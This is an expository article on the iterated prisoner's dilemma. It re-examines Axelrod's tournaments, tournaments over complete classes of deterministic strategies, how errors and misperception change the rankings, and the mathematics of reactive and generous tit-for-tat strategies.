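Amnon Rapoport and colleagues asked whether tit for tat would still have won the first tournament under another format. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five, held a round robin in each group, and let the three winners play a final round robin. They used the original scores to calculate the results for all 756,756 possible divisions. The program by Tideman and Chieruzzi won 30.0% of these tournaments. The program by Stein and Amnon Rapoport, which had come sixth in the original tournament, won 24.8%, and tit for tat won 11.0%. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1% of cases, but won only about a quarter of its finals.

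The finals mostly measured a trivial advantage from defecting in the last two rounds. Only two of the nice programs did this, Tideman and Chieruzzi's and Stein and Rapoport's. In a final between three nice programs, it wins by at most three points out of about 1,800. If none of the three does it, they all score exactly 1,800 and a random draw picks the winner. The same applies to another test, a round robin among only the eight nice programs. Stein and Rapoport won it and tit for tat tied for last, four points behind out of nearly 4,800. The unknown match lengths in the second tournament removed this advantage, and tit for tat won that tournament too.

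The payoffs matter more. Suppose mutual defection had paid 2 points instead of 1, which still gives a prisoner's dilemma, and every program had made the same moves. Each program would have gained a point for every round of mutual defection. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program and Graaskamp's scored 310 and 305 against each other, which is possible only if both defected in at least 128 of the 200 rounds. Tit for tat and Graaskamp's program can both have defected in only one or two rounds. Over all fifteen matches, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program would have gained at least 100 points more than tit for tat. It had trailed tit for tat by only about 60, so it would have come first.

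Rapoport and colleagues suggest a more extreme case, with 200 points for defecting against a cooperator, −200 for the cooperator, 1 each for mutual cooperation, and −1 each for mutual defection. A single defection by an opponent would then cancel everything a player had earned from a whole match of cooperation. They conjecture that tit for tat might not win under these payoffs, but they did not run the tournament. Axelrod tested a different change by rerunning the first tournament with a 1% chance that a program would misperceive its opponent's last move, and tit for tat won again.

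The success of nice programs held up better than tit for tat's first place. The eight nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, and both programs that could have displaced tit for tat, Tideman and Chieruzzi's and Nydegger's, were nice. Rapoport and colleagues object that a program's rank depends on matches between other programs, but its score does not. Tit for tat would have averaged 504 points against these opponents regardless of how they did against each other. Axelrod also argued that no strategy is best against every set of opponents.

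Some of Axelrod's other advice, including not envying the opponent's score and not being too clever, has held up less well in later and larger fields. Knight and colleagues entered the programs from the second tournament in a field of 272 strategies. The best of them, Borufsen's more elaborate relative of tit for tat, came sixteenth. Researchers had trained most of the strategies above it by computer. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* summarises a study of 195 strategies, in which the winners were nice and reciprocal, as Axelrod had recommended, but also clever and slightly envious.

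## Tournaments that enter every deterministic strategy of a given memory

In both of Axelrod's tournaments, the top rankings depended on which programs people submitted. An organiser can avoid this by entering every deterministic strategy that uses a given amount of memory. Beaufils, Delahaye and Mathieu (1998) call such a set a complete class in *Complete Classes of Strategies for the Classical Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Because the strategies are deterministic, every match eventually repeats a cycle of moves, and its score can be calculated exactly.

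### Counting the strategies

A deterministic strategy has one fixed reply for each situation it can tell apart, so the square of reactive strategies has 2² = 4 corners and the memory-one cube has 2⁴ = 16. Including the opening move doubles these numbers to 8 and 32.

Some of the 32 are duplicates. A strategy that opens with defection and defects after both DC and DD never cooperates, so it never uses its replies to CC and CD. Those two replies can be filled in four ways, so always defect enters the tournament four times. Always cooperate also enters four times, so the 32 entries contain only 26 different strategies.

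A strategy that remembers X of its own moves and Y of its opponent's can distinguish 2^(X+Y) situations, so each extra move remembered doubles that number. The number of possible strategies also depends on how they choose their opening moves, before there is enough history to remember. Mathieu and Delahaye fix these moves in advance, while Kretz lets each one depend on the rounds before it.

| Own moves, opponent's moves | Situations | Strategies, fixed opening | Strategies, flexible opening |
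|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 0, 2 | 4 | 64 | 128 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| 2, 2 | 16 | 262,144 | 2,097,152 |
| 3, 3 | 64 | 2⁶⁷ | 2⁸⁵ |

In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) coded the last of these classes in a third way. Each strategy had 64 bits for its replies and six for three imaginary rounds before the match, which set its opening moves. With 70 bits, there are 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, possible strategies. A computer checking 100 of them a second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 4% by now (Axelrod wrote less than 1%).

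Axelrod therefore searched the class with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the best strategies found so far. Each run had 20 strategies and 50 generations, and he scored the strategies against eight programs that represented the second tournament. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical strategy at the end scored at least 450 points, compared with 428 for tit for tat. These strategies defected first to find out whom they could exploit, and Axelrod doubted that they would do well against other sets of opponents.

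### Kretz's tournaments

Kretz ran full tournaments for six classes of strategies, from the 8 reactive strategies to the 32,768 that depend on the opponent's last three moves. The largest class has about 537 million pairings. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds in the smallest class, at least 10,000 in the others, and up to 30,000 in the largest. Kretz scored the same moves under seventeen payoff matrices, all with S = 0. Each matrix uses the smallest whole numbers that fit one possible combination of conditions, such as whether 2R is greater than T, which is true in eleven of the seventeen.

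The table shows which strategies remained after Kretz eliminated below-average scorers. The two payoff matrices differ only in P, and each strategy also played a copy of itself.

| Own moves, opponent's moves | Strategies | Survivors at 5, 3, 1, 0 | Survivors at 5, 3, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | Always defect | Tit for tat |
| 1, 1 | 32 | Grim, tit for tat | Grim, tit for tat |
| 0, 2 | 128 | One odd rule, described below | Tit for tat and three variants |
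| 1, 2 | 8,192 | 23, including tit for tat | 35, including tit for tat |
| 2, 1 | 8,192 | 12, not including tit for tat | One near-copy of tit for tat |
| 0, 3 | 32,768 | 74, including tit for tat | 117, including tit for tat |

The odd rule defects on its first move and cooperates on its second. After that, it cooperates only when the opponent has just switched from cooperation to defection. It seems unlikely that anyone would submit this rule to a tournament, but under the usual payoffs it beat 127 others.

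The winners could also take a long time to settle. Under the usual payoffs, they stopped changing after 8 rounds in the class of 32, but only after 2,188 rounds in the class that remembers one own move and two of the opponent's. In the largest class, the winners were still changing after 30,000 rounds under one matrix. Kretz calls the results for that class preliminary, partly because rounding errors could wrongly remove a strategy whose score is exactly average.

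### Why a small change in payoffs changes the winner

Always defect has a built-in advantage in a complete class. For every strategy in the class, there is another that makes the opposite move in every round against always defect, so always defect meets cooperation exactly half the time and averages (T + P)/2. With the usual payoffs that is 3 points a round, the same as for mutual cooperation. In the class of 32, always defect had the highest total under thirteen of Kretz's matrices. Grim had the highest under the other four, the only ones where R is greater than (T + P)/2.

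Always defect does worse as strategies are eliminated, because the ones it exploits drop out. Tit for tat can benefit if it is still in the tournament, but its survival can depend on a very small margin, as in the class of eight. The table gives each strategy's long-run points per round, added up over its eight matches.

| Strategy | P = 1 | P = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, and a variant that cooperates in round one only | 24 each | 28 each |
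| Opposite of the opponent's last move, opening with D | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| Tit for tat | **18** | **20.5** |
| Opposite of the opponent's last move, opening with C | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 16 | 19.5 |
| Always cooperate, and a variant that defects in round one only | 12 each | 12 each |
| Average of the eight | **18** | **20** |

With P = 1, tit for tat's long-run score equals the average, but its poor start leaves it between 1 and 7 points behind, however long the matches are. It is therefore eliminated in the first round of eliminations, and always defect wins. With P = 2, tit for tat scores half a point per round above the average and survives. After two more eliminations, its only remaining opponents are the two defectors. It then earns 7 points a round, including 3 against its own copy, while each defector earns 6.

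Kretz observes that tit for tat won this class whenever T was no greater than R + P. That is true of the seventeen matrices, but not in general. With T = 4.9, R = 3 and P = 1, tit for tat's long-run score is slightly above average, and it wins if the matches are long enough.

Larger classes have many more such thresholds, but not all of these classes are so sensitive to the payoffs. In the two classes where strategies remember one of their own moves, tit for tat survived under all eleven matrices with 2R > T. When 2R was less than T, so that taking turns defecting scored more than steady cooperation, it survived in neither class. Kretz advises anyone using the game to model a real situation, where the payoffs are rarely known exactly, to check whether the conclusions hold under other payoffs.

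### New strategies from complete classes

Mathieu and Delahaye used complete classes to look for strong strategies. They ranked each class by a round robin, with 1,000 rounds per match, and by an evolutionary competition. In the competition, every strategy starts with 100 copies, and its share of the next generation is proportional to its score. They relied mainly on the evolutionary ranking because, as in Kretz's eliminations, strategies that score well by exploiting weak opponents lose that advantage when those opponents disappear. Always defect won the round robin among the 32 memory-one strategies but did not last in the evolutionary competition, where grim, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift did well.

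They then ran two classes of 1,024 strategies, separately and together. The combined run needed about four million matches. Two of their four new strategies won a class, and they built the other two themselves as simpler relatives:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Winner12 | Cooperates twice, then plays win-stay, lose-shift, but keeps defecting if the opponent has defected twice in a row |
| Winner21 | Opens with D, C, then plays tit for tat, but does not return cooperation after two defections of its own |
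| TFT-spiteful | Plays tit for tat until the opponent defects twice in a row, then always defects |
| Spiteful-cc | Cooperates twice, then plays grim |

Winner12 was not entirely new, since the same rule heads the results for its class in the 1998 paper by Beaufils and colleagues.

Mathieu and Delahaye added these strategies to fields of well-known strategies to see whether they also did well outside the classes that produced them. Spiteful-cc came first among 21 strategies with 58,981 points, followed by gradual, TFT-spiteful and winner12. Tit for tat came sixth with 55,666. Spiteful-cc won again when they added the memory-one class, for a total of 53 strategies, and then thirteen probabilistic strategies, for a total of 66. Gradual won in a different field of 34 strategies.

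The largest test had 5,021 entrants, made up of the 21 strategies and 1,250 drawn at random from each of the classes that remember two, three, four and five rounds. On average over twenty repetitions, TFT-spiteful, spiteful-cc and winner12 took the top three places and gradual came fourth. Mathieu and Delahaye conclude that tit for tat is not severe enough and grim a little too severe, and that the best strategies combine the two. Kretz's results offer some support, because the near-copy of tit for tat in the table above also stops returning cooperation after two defections of its own, and it was among the survivors under nine matrices.

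The evidence that payoffs matter little is weaker. Mathieu and Delahaye tried one alternative set, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = 0, and got much the same ranking. Because P equals S in that set, defecting against a defector gains nothing, so the game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma.

### What the method still leaves to choice

Winner21 won the combined field of 2,048 strategies but came sixteenth of 66 in the mixed field, and its opening explains much of the difference. Every strategy in the class that produced it has two fixed opening moves and then responds only to the opponent's last move. None of them can respond to the opponent's first move, so defecting in round one goes unpunished within the class. Tit for tat and grim do respond to that move, but the class excludes them because their second move depends on the first round. A class can therefore contain every strategy its coding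 allows and still omit the best-known ones.

Entering every strategy also gives each rule the same weight, however strange. Only a quarter of the 32 memory-one entries are nice, since a nice strategy must open with C and cooperate after CC. The proportion halves with each further round of memory. By comparison, 8 of 15 programs were nice in Axelrod's first tournament and 39 of 63 in his second. Beaufils and colleagues noticed the imbalance and also ran smaller classes with equal numbers of cooperative and defecting openings. They warned that a strategy can do well in a complete class and fail elsewhere. In their evolutionary runs, Grim ranked first among 32 strategies, 21st when they added it to 64 and 37th when they added it to 1,024.

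The choice of which class of strategies to enter can also mislead. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, using a probabilistic strategy that looks at the opponent's last two moves. It always cooperates if both were cooperation, cooperates with probability 0.85 if one was, and never cooperates if neither was. With R = 2, S = −1, T = 3 and P = 0, it earns 2 points a round against its own copy, and no other strategy that looks only at the opponent's last two moves can do better against it. But a player who alternates between C and D earns 2.05 a round against it, because that player always faces a 0.85 chance of cooperation and so averages 1.55 when it cooperates and 2.55 when it defects. The alternating strategy is missing from the class because it responds to its own last move.

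The full set of memory-one strategies does not have this problem, since every strategy in it has a best reply that is also in it. This holds for one opponent at a time, but in a round robin a longer memory can still help because it lets a player tell opponents apart and treat them differently.

### Grids and samples for probabilistic strategies

No tournament can enter every probabilistic strategy, because there are infinitely many even of the reactive ones. In *Stratégies probabilistes à mémoire de 1 coup au dilemme itéré du prisonnier*, Delahaye and Mathieu (2018) limited each of the four memory-one probabilities to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which with two opening moves gives 2 × 6⁴ = 2,592 strategies. They played each match five times to reduce the effect of chance. The round-robin winner opens with defection and cooperates only after mutual defection, with probability 0.2. Always defect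 came 42nd. Delahaye and Mathieu give this ranking little weight, since the field was full of weak strategies to exploit, and the evolutionary competition produced quite different winners.

A finer grid, with steps of 0.1, gives 29,282 memory-one strategies. That is too many to enter them all, so Delahaye and Mathieu drew random samples of 2,000 and 4,000, and the same kinds of strategy won the evolutionary competition. With two rounds of memory, even the coarse grid would give more than ten trillion strategies.

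Using a grid of probabilities brings back some of the choice of entrants that complete classes were meant to remove. All 133 strategies that survived the evolutionary competition on the coarse grid always cooperate after mutual cooperation. Of all the strategies on that grid, one in six does this, compared with one in eleven on the finer grid. If the probabilities were drawn from a continuous uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the chance of drawing even one such strategy would be zero.

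## What one random defection or error does to a match

Axelrod's report on the first tournament includes the full record of a match between tit for tat and Joss, which plays tit for tat but defects 10% of the time after its opponent cooperates. Joss defected at random only twice in the 200 rounds, but those two defections lowered each player's score by about 360 points compared with steady cooperation.

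| Rounds | Moves | Tit for tat | Joss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Both cooperate | 15 | 15 |
| 6–24 | Joss defects in even rounds, tit for tat in odd rounds | 45 | 50 |
| 25–200 | Both defect | 176 | 176 |
| Total | | **236** | **241** |

Joss defected at random in rounds 6 and 25. Otherwise, Joss and tit for tat each copied the other's last move, so tit for tat repeated the round 6 defection in round 7, Joss repeated it in round 8, and so on. Axelrod called this an echo. A match between two copying programs contains two separate chains of moves. The defection in round 6 turned one chain to defection, so exactly one player defected in each round from 6 to 24. The defection in round 25 turned the other chain, and from then on both players defected every time.

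Neither Joss nor tit for tat ever cooperates right after the other player defects, so neither chain could recover. Each chain passes through Joss every second round, with a 10% chance of turning to defection each time. On average, both chains have turned after about 30 rounds, so the printed match was not unusual, and its scores are close to the averages over all five.

### Cycles that play can leave

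The cycle method for deterministic strategies relies on players always responding to the same situation in the same way, so a single random move breaks it. Suppose two tit-for-tat players each have a small error rate ε. An error then occurs on average once in about 1/(2ε) rounds, or once in 50 rounds if the error rate is 1%. Between errors the players follow a cycle, but each error can move them into a different one.

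The long-run score then depends on how much time the players spend in each cycle. According to *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025), when memory-one strategies have any error rate above 0 and up to ½, the long-run shares of time do not depend on how the match began.

A match between two tit-for-tat players can follow one of three cycles: steady cooperation, steady defection, or alternation, with the players taking turns defecting. If errors are rare, the chance that both players err in the same round is negligible, so only single errors matter.

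- From steady cooperation, an error by either player leads to alternation. The chance of leaving is 2ε per round.
- From steady defection, an error by either player also leads to alternation, again with a chance of 2ε.
- During alternation, one player is due to defect and the other to cooperate. If the one due to defect errs, both cooperate. If the one due to cooperate errs, both defect. Each has a chance of ε.

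In the long run, the players must enter each cycle as often as they leave it. If they spend a share a of the rounds in steady cooperation and a share m in alternation, then 2εa = εm, so m is twice a. The same holds for steady defection. The shares are therefore a quarter cooperation, a quarter defection and a half alternation, which gives each player

¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 + ½ × 2.5 = 2.25

points a round, or (R + S + T + P)/4. Without errors, they would have earned 3.

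In the long run, a pair that errs once in a million moves does no better than a pair that errs once in a hundred. Rarer errors disrupt play less often, but each disruption lasts longer because the players wait longer for another error to end it. The long-run result is exactly the same for any error rate between 0 and 1. Each chain of copied moves switches between cooperation and defection at random, so it spends half its time in each. The two chains are independent, so all four outcomes are equally common.

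Tit for tat's inability to correct mistakes showed up in Axelrod's tournaments in its match with Joss, although Joss's random defections were deliberate. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, name this inability as one of tit for tat's two weaknesses, but write that it did not become apparent in the tournaments' error-free setting. Joss's randomness can only turn cooperation into defection, so both players end up defecting for 1 point a round. Errors can also turn defection into cooperation, so two tit-for-tat players who make errors always return to cooperation eventually, and then lose it again.

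### The five strategies again

The same counting works for any two deterministic memory-one strategies. Grim against win-stay, lose-shift has two cycles. In one, both cooperate. In the other, grim always defects while win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperation and defection, so the outcomes alternate between DC and DD (grim's move first). Any single error ends mutual cooperation, so the chance of leaving it is about 2ε per round. To return to it after a single error, grim must cooperate by mistake just after a DD round, when win-stay, lose-shift is about to cooperate. This can happen only every second round, so the chance of returning averages ε/2 per round. Leaving is four times as likely as returning, so both cooperate in about a fifth of the rounds. Grim averages about 3 points a round and win-stay, lose-shift about 1.

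A match between win-stay, lose-shift and always cooperate has two possible cycles. In one, both players cooperate, and in the other, win-stay, lose-shift defects while always cooperate keeps cooperating. An error by either player moves the match from one cycle to the other, so they spend half the match in each. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore averages 4 points per round, and always cooperate averages 1.5.

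Some pairs can leave a cycle only if both players err at once. Two grim players stop cooperating after the first error and start again only after a round in which both cooperate by mistake, which has a chance of ε². They both cooperate in a share ε/2 of rounds, so they cooperate less as errors become rarer. Grim against tit for tat also ends up in steady defection. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to steady cooperation after an error, because it is their only cycle, and together they lose 5 points.

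The table gives each row strategy's long-run average against each column strategy, as the error rate approaches zero.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | **2.20** |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3 | 2.15 |
| Grim | 4.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 1.90 |
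| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.70 |

Without errors, tit for tat and grim tied for first place and always defect came last. With errors, always defect comes first, although its average is still exactly 2.20. The averages of the other four fell, by 0.70 for tit for tat and always cooperate, 0.53 for grim and 0.35 for win-stay, lose-shift. The nice strategies had earned 3 points a round from each other, but cooperation now breaks down in most of those matches.

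This ranking is for one small field, and always defect leads because it takes 5 points from always cooperate. Without always cooperate, win-stay, lose-shift comes first with 1.69 points, followed by tit for tat with 1.63, while always defect and grim tie at 1.50. If all five strategies stay but do not play their own copies, always defect wins more easily, with 2.50 to grim's 2.33, and win-stay, lose-shift drops to 1.94 because it no longer earns 3 points against itself.

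### How long the match must be

Even an error rate of one in a million reorders the table because the table assumes an infinite match, in which very rare errors still happen infinitely often. In a finite match, the effect depends on the number of errors each player can expect to make, which is the error rate times the number of rounds.

Suppose two tit-for-tat players have an error rate of 1 in 10,000. In a 200-round match, each makes 0.02 errors on average. About 96% of these matches contain no error, and the expected score is 2.99 points a round. In a million-round match, each makes 100 errors on average, and the expected score is 2.25 points a round. Each player's average score approaches 3 if the error rate goes to zero first and the match length then goes to infinity, but 2.25 if the limits are taken in the opposite order.

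The next table extends the counting to matches in between, assuming that errors are rare and that matches are long enough for the opening rounds not to matter. Each column gives the five strategies' averages for a different expected number of errors per player in a match.

| | Far below 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | Far above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.60 | 2.53 | 2.20 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| Grim | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 2.07 |
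| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.30 | 2.17 | 2.15 |
| Always cooperate | 2.40 | 2.29 | 1.90 | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| Always defect | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Tit for tat no longer ties for first place once errors are possible, because grim scores more than it does after an error against always cooperate. Tit for tat and always defect score the same when each player makes about one error per match. Always defect takes the lead at about 3.3 errors per player per match, when it overtakes win-stay, lose-shift, the last strategy ahead of it.

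Axelrod reran the first tournament with misperceived moves, at two errors per player per match, which is in the middle of this range. At that rate, two tit-for-tat players would expect about 490 points each instead of 600. Tit for tat still won the rerun, presumably because its rivals lost points too. Errors lower its score, but whether they also lower its rank depends on the other entrants.

### All sixteen two-state machines

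In 1995, Nowak, Sigmund and Esam El-Sedy extended this analysis to all sixteen deterministic memory-one strategies, treating each as a two-state machine, and worked out the limiting shares of the four outcomes for every pair. *The Trembling Hand Approach to Automata in Iterated Games* (El Seidy, Arafat and Taha, 2013) gives the full table of shares and adds a correction for error rates that are small but not vanishing.

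El Seidy and colleagues write the chances of moving from one outcome to the next as an error-free part plus terms in ε and ε², then solve for the long-run shares one power of ε at a time. If a pair has several cycles, the error-free part doesn't determine the shares, because any mixture of the cycles satisfies it. The terms in ε, and for some pairs those in ε², determine the mixture. This calculation is an algebraic form of the balance of entries and exits described above.

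Two win-stay, lose-shift players average 3 − 5ε points a round, where ε is the error rate, so they earn 2.95 when ε is 1%. The average for two tit-for-tat players needs no correction from its limit as ε approaches zero. For the five strategies in the table, an error rate of 1% moves the averages at most about 0.02 from their limits and doesn't change the ranking.

The shares can also be used to score a round robin among all sixteen vectors with the usual payoffs. Always defect comes first, as it did in the error-free tournament of all 32 memory-one entries. It averages 3.00, compared with 2.93 for grim, 2.70 for win-stay, lose-shift and 2.18 for tit for tat. As in other complete classes, strategies that exploit weak entrants take most of the top places.

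A strategy's score against its own copy is a better measure of whether it can keep cooperation going. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* finds that only three of the sixteen strategies cooperate fully with themselves when errors are rare. In El Seidy and colleagues' table, these are always cooperate, win-stay lose-shift, and the vector (1, 1, 1, 0), which defects only after both players have defected. Two players using (1, 1, 1, 0) return to full cooperation immediately after a single error, because both cooperate after a round in which only one defected. They stop cooperating only if both err in the same round, and any single error then restores cooperation. The strategy does badly against always defect, cooperating two thirds of the time and averaging 0.33 points, compared with 0.5 for win-stay lose-shift and 0 for always cooperate.

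### Errors of perception

A player can also misread the opponent's move. El Seidy and colleagues show that this can lead to quite different results from playing the wrong move by mistake. Tit for tat plays the wrong move whenever it misreads the last one, so both kinds of error affect it in the same way. Always defect and always cooperate ignore the opponent's moves, so misreading them changes nothing. Grim can misread cooperation as defection and stop cooperating, but once it has defected, it goes on defecting whatever it sees.

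If misreading the opponent's last move is the only possible error, grim never returns to cooperation. In the long run it earns 5 points a round against always cooperate, up from 4.33, and its average across the five strategies rises to 2.20, the same as always defect. Win-stay, lose-shift falls to 2.05 and always cooperate to 1.50, while tit for tat stays at 1.90. El Seidy and colleagues also allow players to misremember their own last move. Grim could then forget that it had defected and start cooperating again.

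Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover when one misreads a move, just as they do when one plays the wrong move. Romero (2011), in *Finite Automata in Undiscounted Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, studied players who each receive only an imperfect private signal of the other's move, and found that win-stay, lose-shift leads to cooperation when players are limited to two-state machines.

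### The case for strategies that use chance

According to Nowak and Sigmund, the economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 1984 that one wrong move makes two tit-for-tat players alternate endlessly between defection and cooperation. This is true only if no more mistakes happen. Further mistakes end the alternation, but half the time it ends in mutual defection.

Nowak and Sigmund granted that such a mistake is unlikely in a computer tournament, but expected it in nature, where an animal may fail to carry out an action or misjudge another animal's. They cited Manfred Milinski's experiments on sticklebacks and Michael Lombardo's data on tree swallows, both from 1987. In their reading, a partner's last move only makes an animal more or less ready to cooperate. They also quoted the ecologist Robert May, who in 1987 had called for theorists to take "more account of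 intrinsic stochasticities".

They therefore proposed studying reactive strategies, with a third probability for cooperating in the first round. A designer can make such a strategy answer some defections with cooperation, so that ending an echo of defections doesn't depend on a lucky mistake.

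## Strategies that answer the opponent's last move with a probability

A match between two of Nowak and Sigmund's reactive strategies can be solved exactly in a few lines. The solution also covers errors, because a reactive strategy with errors is another pair (p, q). *Repeated PD game with stochastic reactive strategies*, lecture notes that draw on Nowak and Sigmund's 1990 and 1992 papers, contains the derivation.

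### How often each player cooperates

Suppose one player uses (p, q) and the other uses (p′, q′). Let c(n) be the first player's probability of cooperating in round n, and c′(n) the second player's. The first player cooperates with probability p if the opponent has just cooperated and q if not, so

c(n) = p × c′(n − 1) + q × (1 − c′(n − 1)) = q + r × c′(n − 1), where r = p − q.

The number r measures how strongly a player responds to the opponent. It is 1 for tit for tat, 0 for any strategy that ignores the opponent, and −1 for (0, 1), the opposite of tit for tat.

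The second player's probability follows the same rule with q′ and r′. Putting one equation into the other links the first player's probability to its own value two rounds earlier:

c(n) = (q + r q′) + r r′ × c(n − 2).

If the probability settles down, it must settle at the value v that this equation leaves unchanged, which is

v = (q + r q′) / (1 − r r′).

The difference between c(n) and v is multiplied by r r′ every two rounds, so it goes to zero whatever the opening moves were, as long as r r′ lies strictly between −1 and 1. The only exceptions are matches in which each player uses either tit for tat or its opposite. The opening moves still matter in those matches because they are deterministic. Nowak's *Stochastic strategies in the prisoner's dilemma* (1990), which analyses all reactive strategies in the infinite game, can therefore ignore the first move.

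### From cooperation to points

To calculate a score from these probabilities, one also needs to know how often both players cooperate in the same round. For reactive strategies this is c × c′, because the two players' moves in any one round are independent, even though each player responds to the other. The moves form two separate chains, as in the echoes between tit for tat and Joss, and each chain has its own opening move and its own random draws. The two moves in a round always belong to different chains.

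Sigmund (2010), in *The Calculus of Selfishness*, also proves with algebra that the two players' moves in each round are independent. The moves are independent exactly when P(CC)P(DD) − P(CD)P(DC) = 0. Each round multiplies this difference by r r′. The difference starts at zero because the players choose their opening moves separately, so it remains zero in every later round.

A player's expected payoff in a round is therefore

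R c c′ + S c (1 − c′) + T (1 − c) c′ + P (1 − c)(1 − c′),

which with the usual payoffs comes to 1 + 4c′ − c − c c′. For an infinite match, the long-run values v and v′ replace c and c′.

### Tit for tat against Joss

Joss is the reactive strategy (0.9, 0), so r r′ = 0.9 in its match with tit for tat, and v = 0 for both players. Over 200 rounds, however, the early cooperation still counts. If both open with cooperation, their probabilities of cooperating are:

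| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Joss | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Adding up 200 rounds gives an expected 20 cooperative moves for tit for tat and 19 for Joss. Multiplying the two rows and adding gives 10 rounds in which both cooperate. The expected scores are then

- 200 + 4 × 19 − 20 − 10 = 246 for tit for tat, and
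- 200 + 4 × 20 − 19 − 10 = 251 for Joss.

If Joss also defects 10% of the time in the first round, both figures drop by 2 points.

Axelrod's five matches averaged 225 and 230, each 21 points below the expected score. These shortfalls are well within the range of chance, since the standard deviation is about 34 points for a single match and about 15 for a five-match average.

### The jump at tit for tat

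When a player meets its own copy, both cooperate at the same long-run rate, and the formula simplifies to

s = q / (1 − p + q).

Here 1 − p is the probability of answering cooperation with defection, and q is the probability of answering defection with cooperation. The long-run rate of cooperation depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. If they are equal, the players cooperate half the time, whether both are 0.3 or one in a billion.

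For tit for tat, both numbers are zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Strategies very close to tit for tat can therefore earn very different long-run payoffs, depending on the direction in which they differ from it. The lecture notes label this point "Non-analytic behaviour at TFT!" The table shows the average points per round that two copies of the same strategy earn if both open with cooperation.

| Strategy (p, q) | 200 rounds | 10,000 rounds | Infinite match |
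|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), tit for tat | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| (1, 0.001) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 2.90 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
| (0.999, 0) | 2.90 | 1.25 | 1 |

Moving the last three strategies closer to tit for tat while keeping the ratio of q to 1 − p fixed would not change the last column. Other ratios give every value between 1 and 3.

Sigmund interprets these ratios by assuming that an intended cooperation fails with probability ε and an intended defection with probability kε. Tit for tat then becomes (1 − ε, kε), and two such players cooperate a share k/(1 + k) of the time, however small ε is. Equal error rates (k = 1) give the 2.25 points found earlier by counting cycles. But k may well be close to 0, because a player who wants to donate can run out of money, while hardly anyone donates out of absent-mindedness. With k = 0, two tit-for-tat players end up defecting for good and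 earn 1 point a round.

On the square of reactive strategies, the long-run rate s at which a strategy cooperates with its own copy is constant along any straight line through the tit-for-tat corner. Sigmund shows that two strategies on the same line also cooperate with each other at that rate. If they lie on different lines, the one with the higher s cooperates more often in their match and so scores less. Tit for tat lies on every such line, and its long-run cooperation rate against a probabilistic reactive strategy is that strategy's s, which is 0 for Joss and ½ for random.

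In a match of fixed length, the expected score is a polynomial in p and q, so it has no jumps. Longer matches only make the score change more steeply near the corner, as the 10,000-round column shows.

The jump also disappears if the match continues after each round with probability w below 1. Let both players open with cooperation, and weight each round by its chance of being played. Sigmund's formula for the share of cooperation between two copies then simplifies to

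(1 − w + wq) / (1 − w + w(1 − p) + wq).

When p = 1 and q = 0, this equals 1 instead of 0/0. The chance of the match ending, 1 − w, enters the formula in the same way as forgiveness does, because each new match starts with no record of past moves. In Axelrod's second tournament, 1 − w was 0.00346, so deviations from tit for tat well below that size would hardly have affected the scores.

### How much to forgive

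Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that tit for tat performs drastically worse at arbitrarily low levels of noise. Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, which a player can do without risking exploitation. The resulting strategy, generous tit for tat or (1, q), keeps p at 1, which Nowak's 1990 analysis found necessary for a reactive strategy to withstand invasion by others.

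When two generous players meet and one defects by mistake, the other defects in return with probability 1 − q, the first responds to that defection in the same way, and so on. One mistake therefore leads to an average of 1/q defections, including the mistake itself. Each defection lowers the pair's combined score by 2R − T − S, which is 1 point with the usual payoffs. If the error rate ε is small, each player loses about ε/q points a round, so more forgiveness always helps in this match.

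The limit on generosity comes from opponents who might exploit it. An opponent of generous tit for tat needs to consider only its own last move, because nothing else affects what generous tit for tat does next. The best reply is therefore to always cooperate, always defect, or alternate.

- A player who defects once and then cooperates again gains T − R in the first of these rounds. In the next round it meets defection with probability 1 − q and then loses R − S. This does not pay if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).
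- A player who always defects earns T a share q of the time and P otherwise. This is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P).

The highest safe probability of forgiving a defection is the smaller of these two numbers. With the usual payoffs they are 1/3 and 1/2, so the limit is 1/3. At that limit, an opponent that always defects earns 5/3 + 2/3 = 7/3 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating, and one that alternates between cooperating and defecting earns exactly 3.

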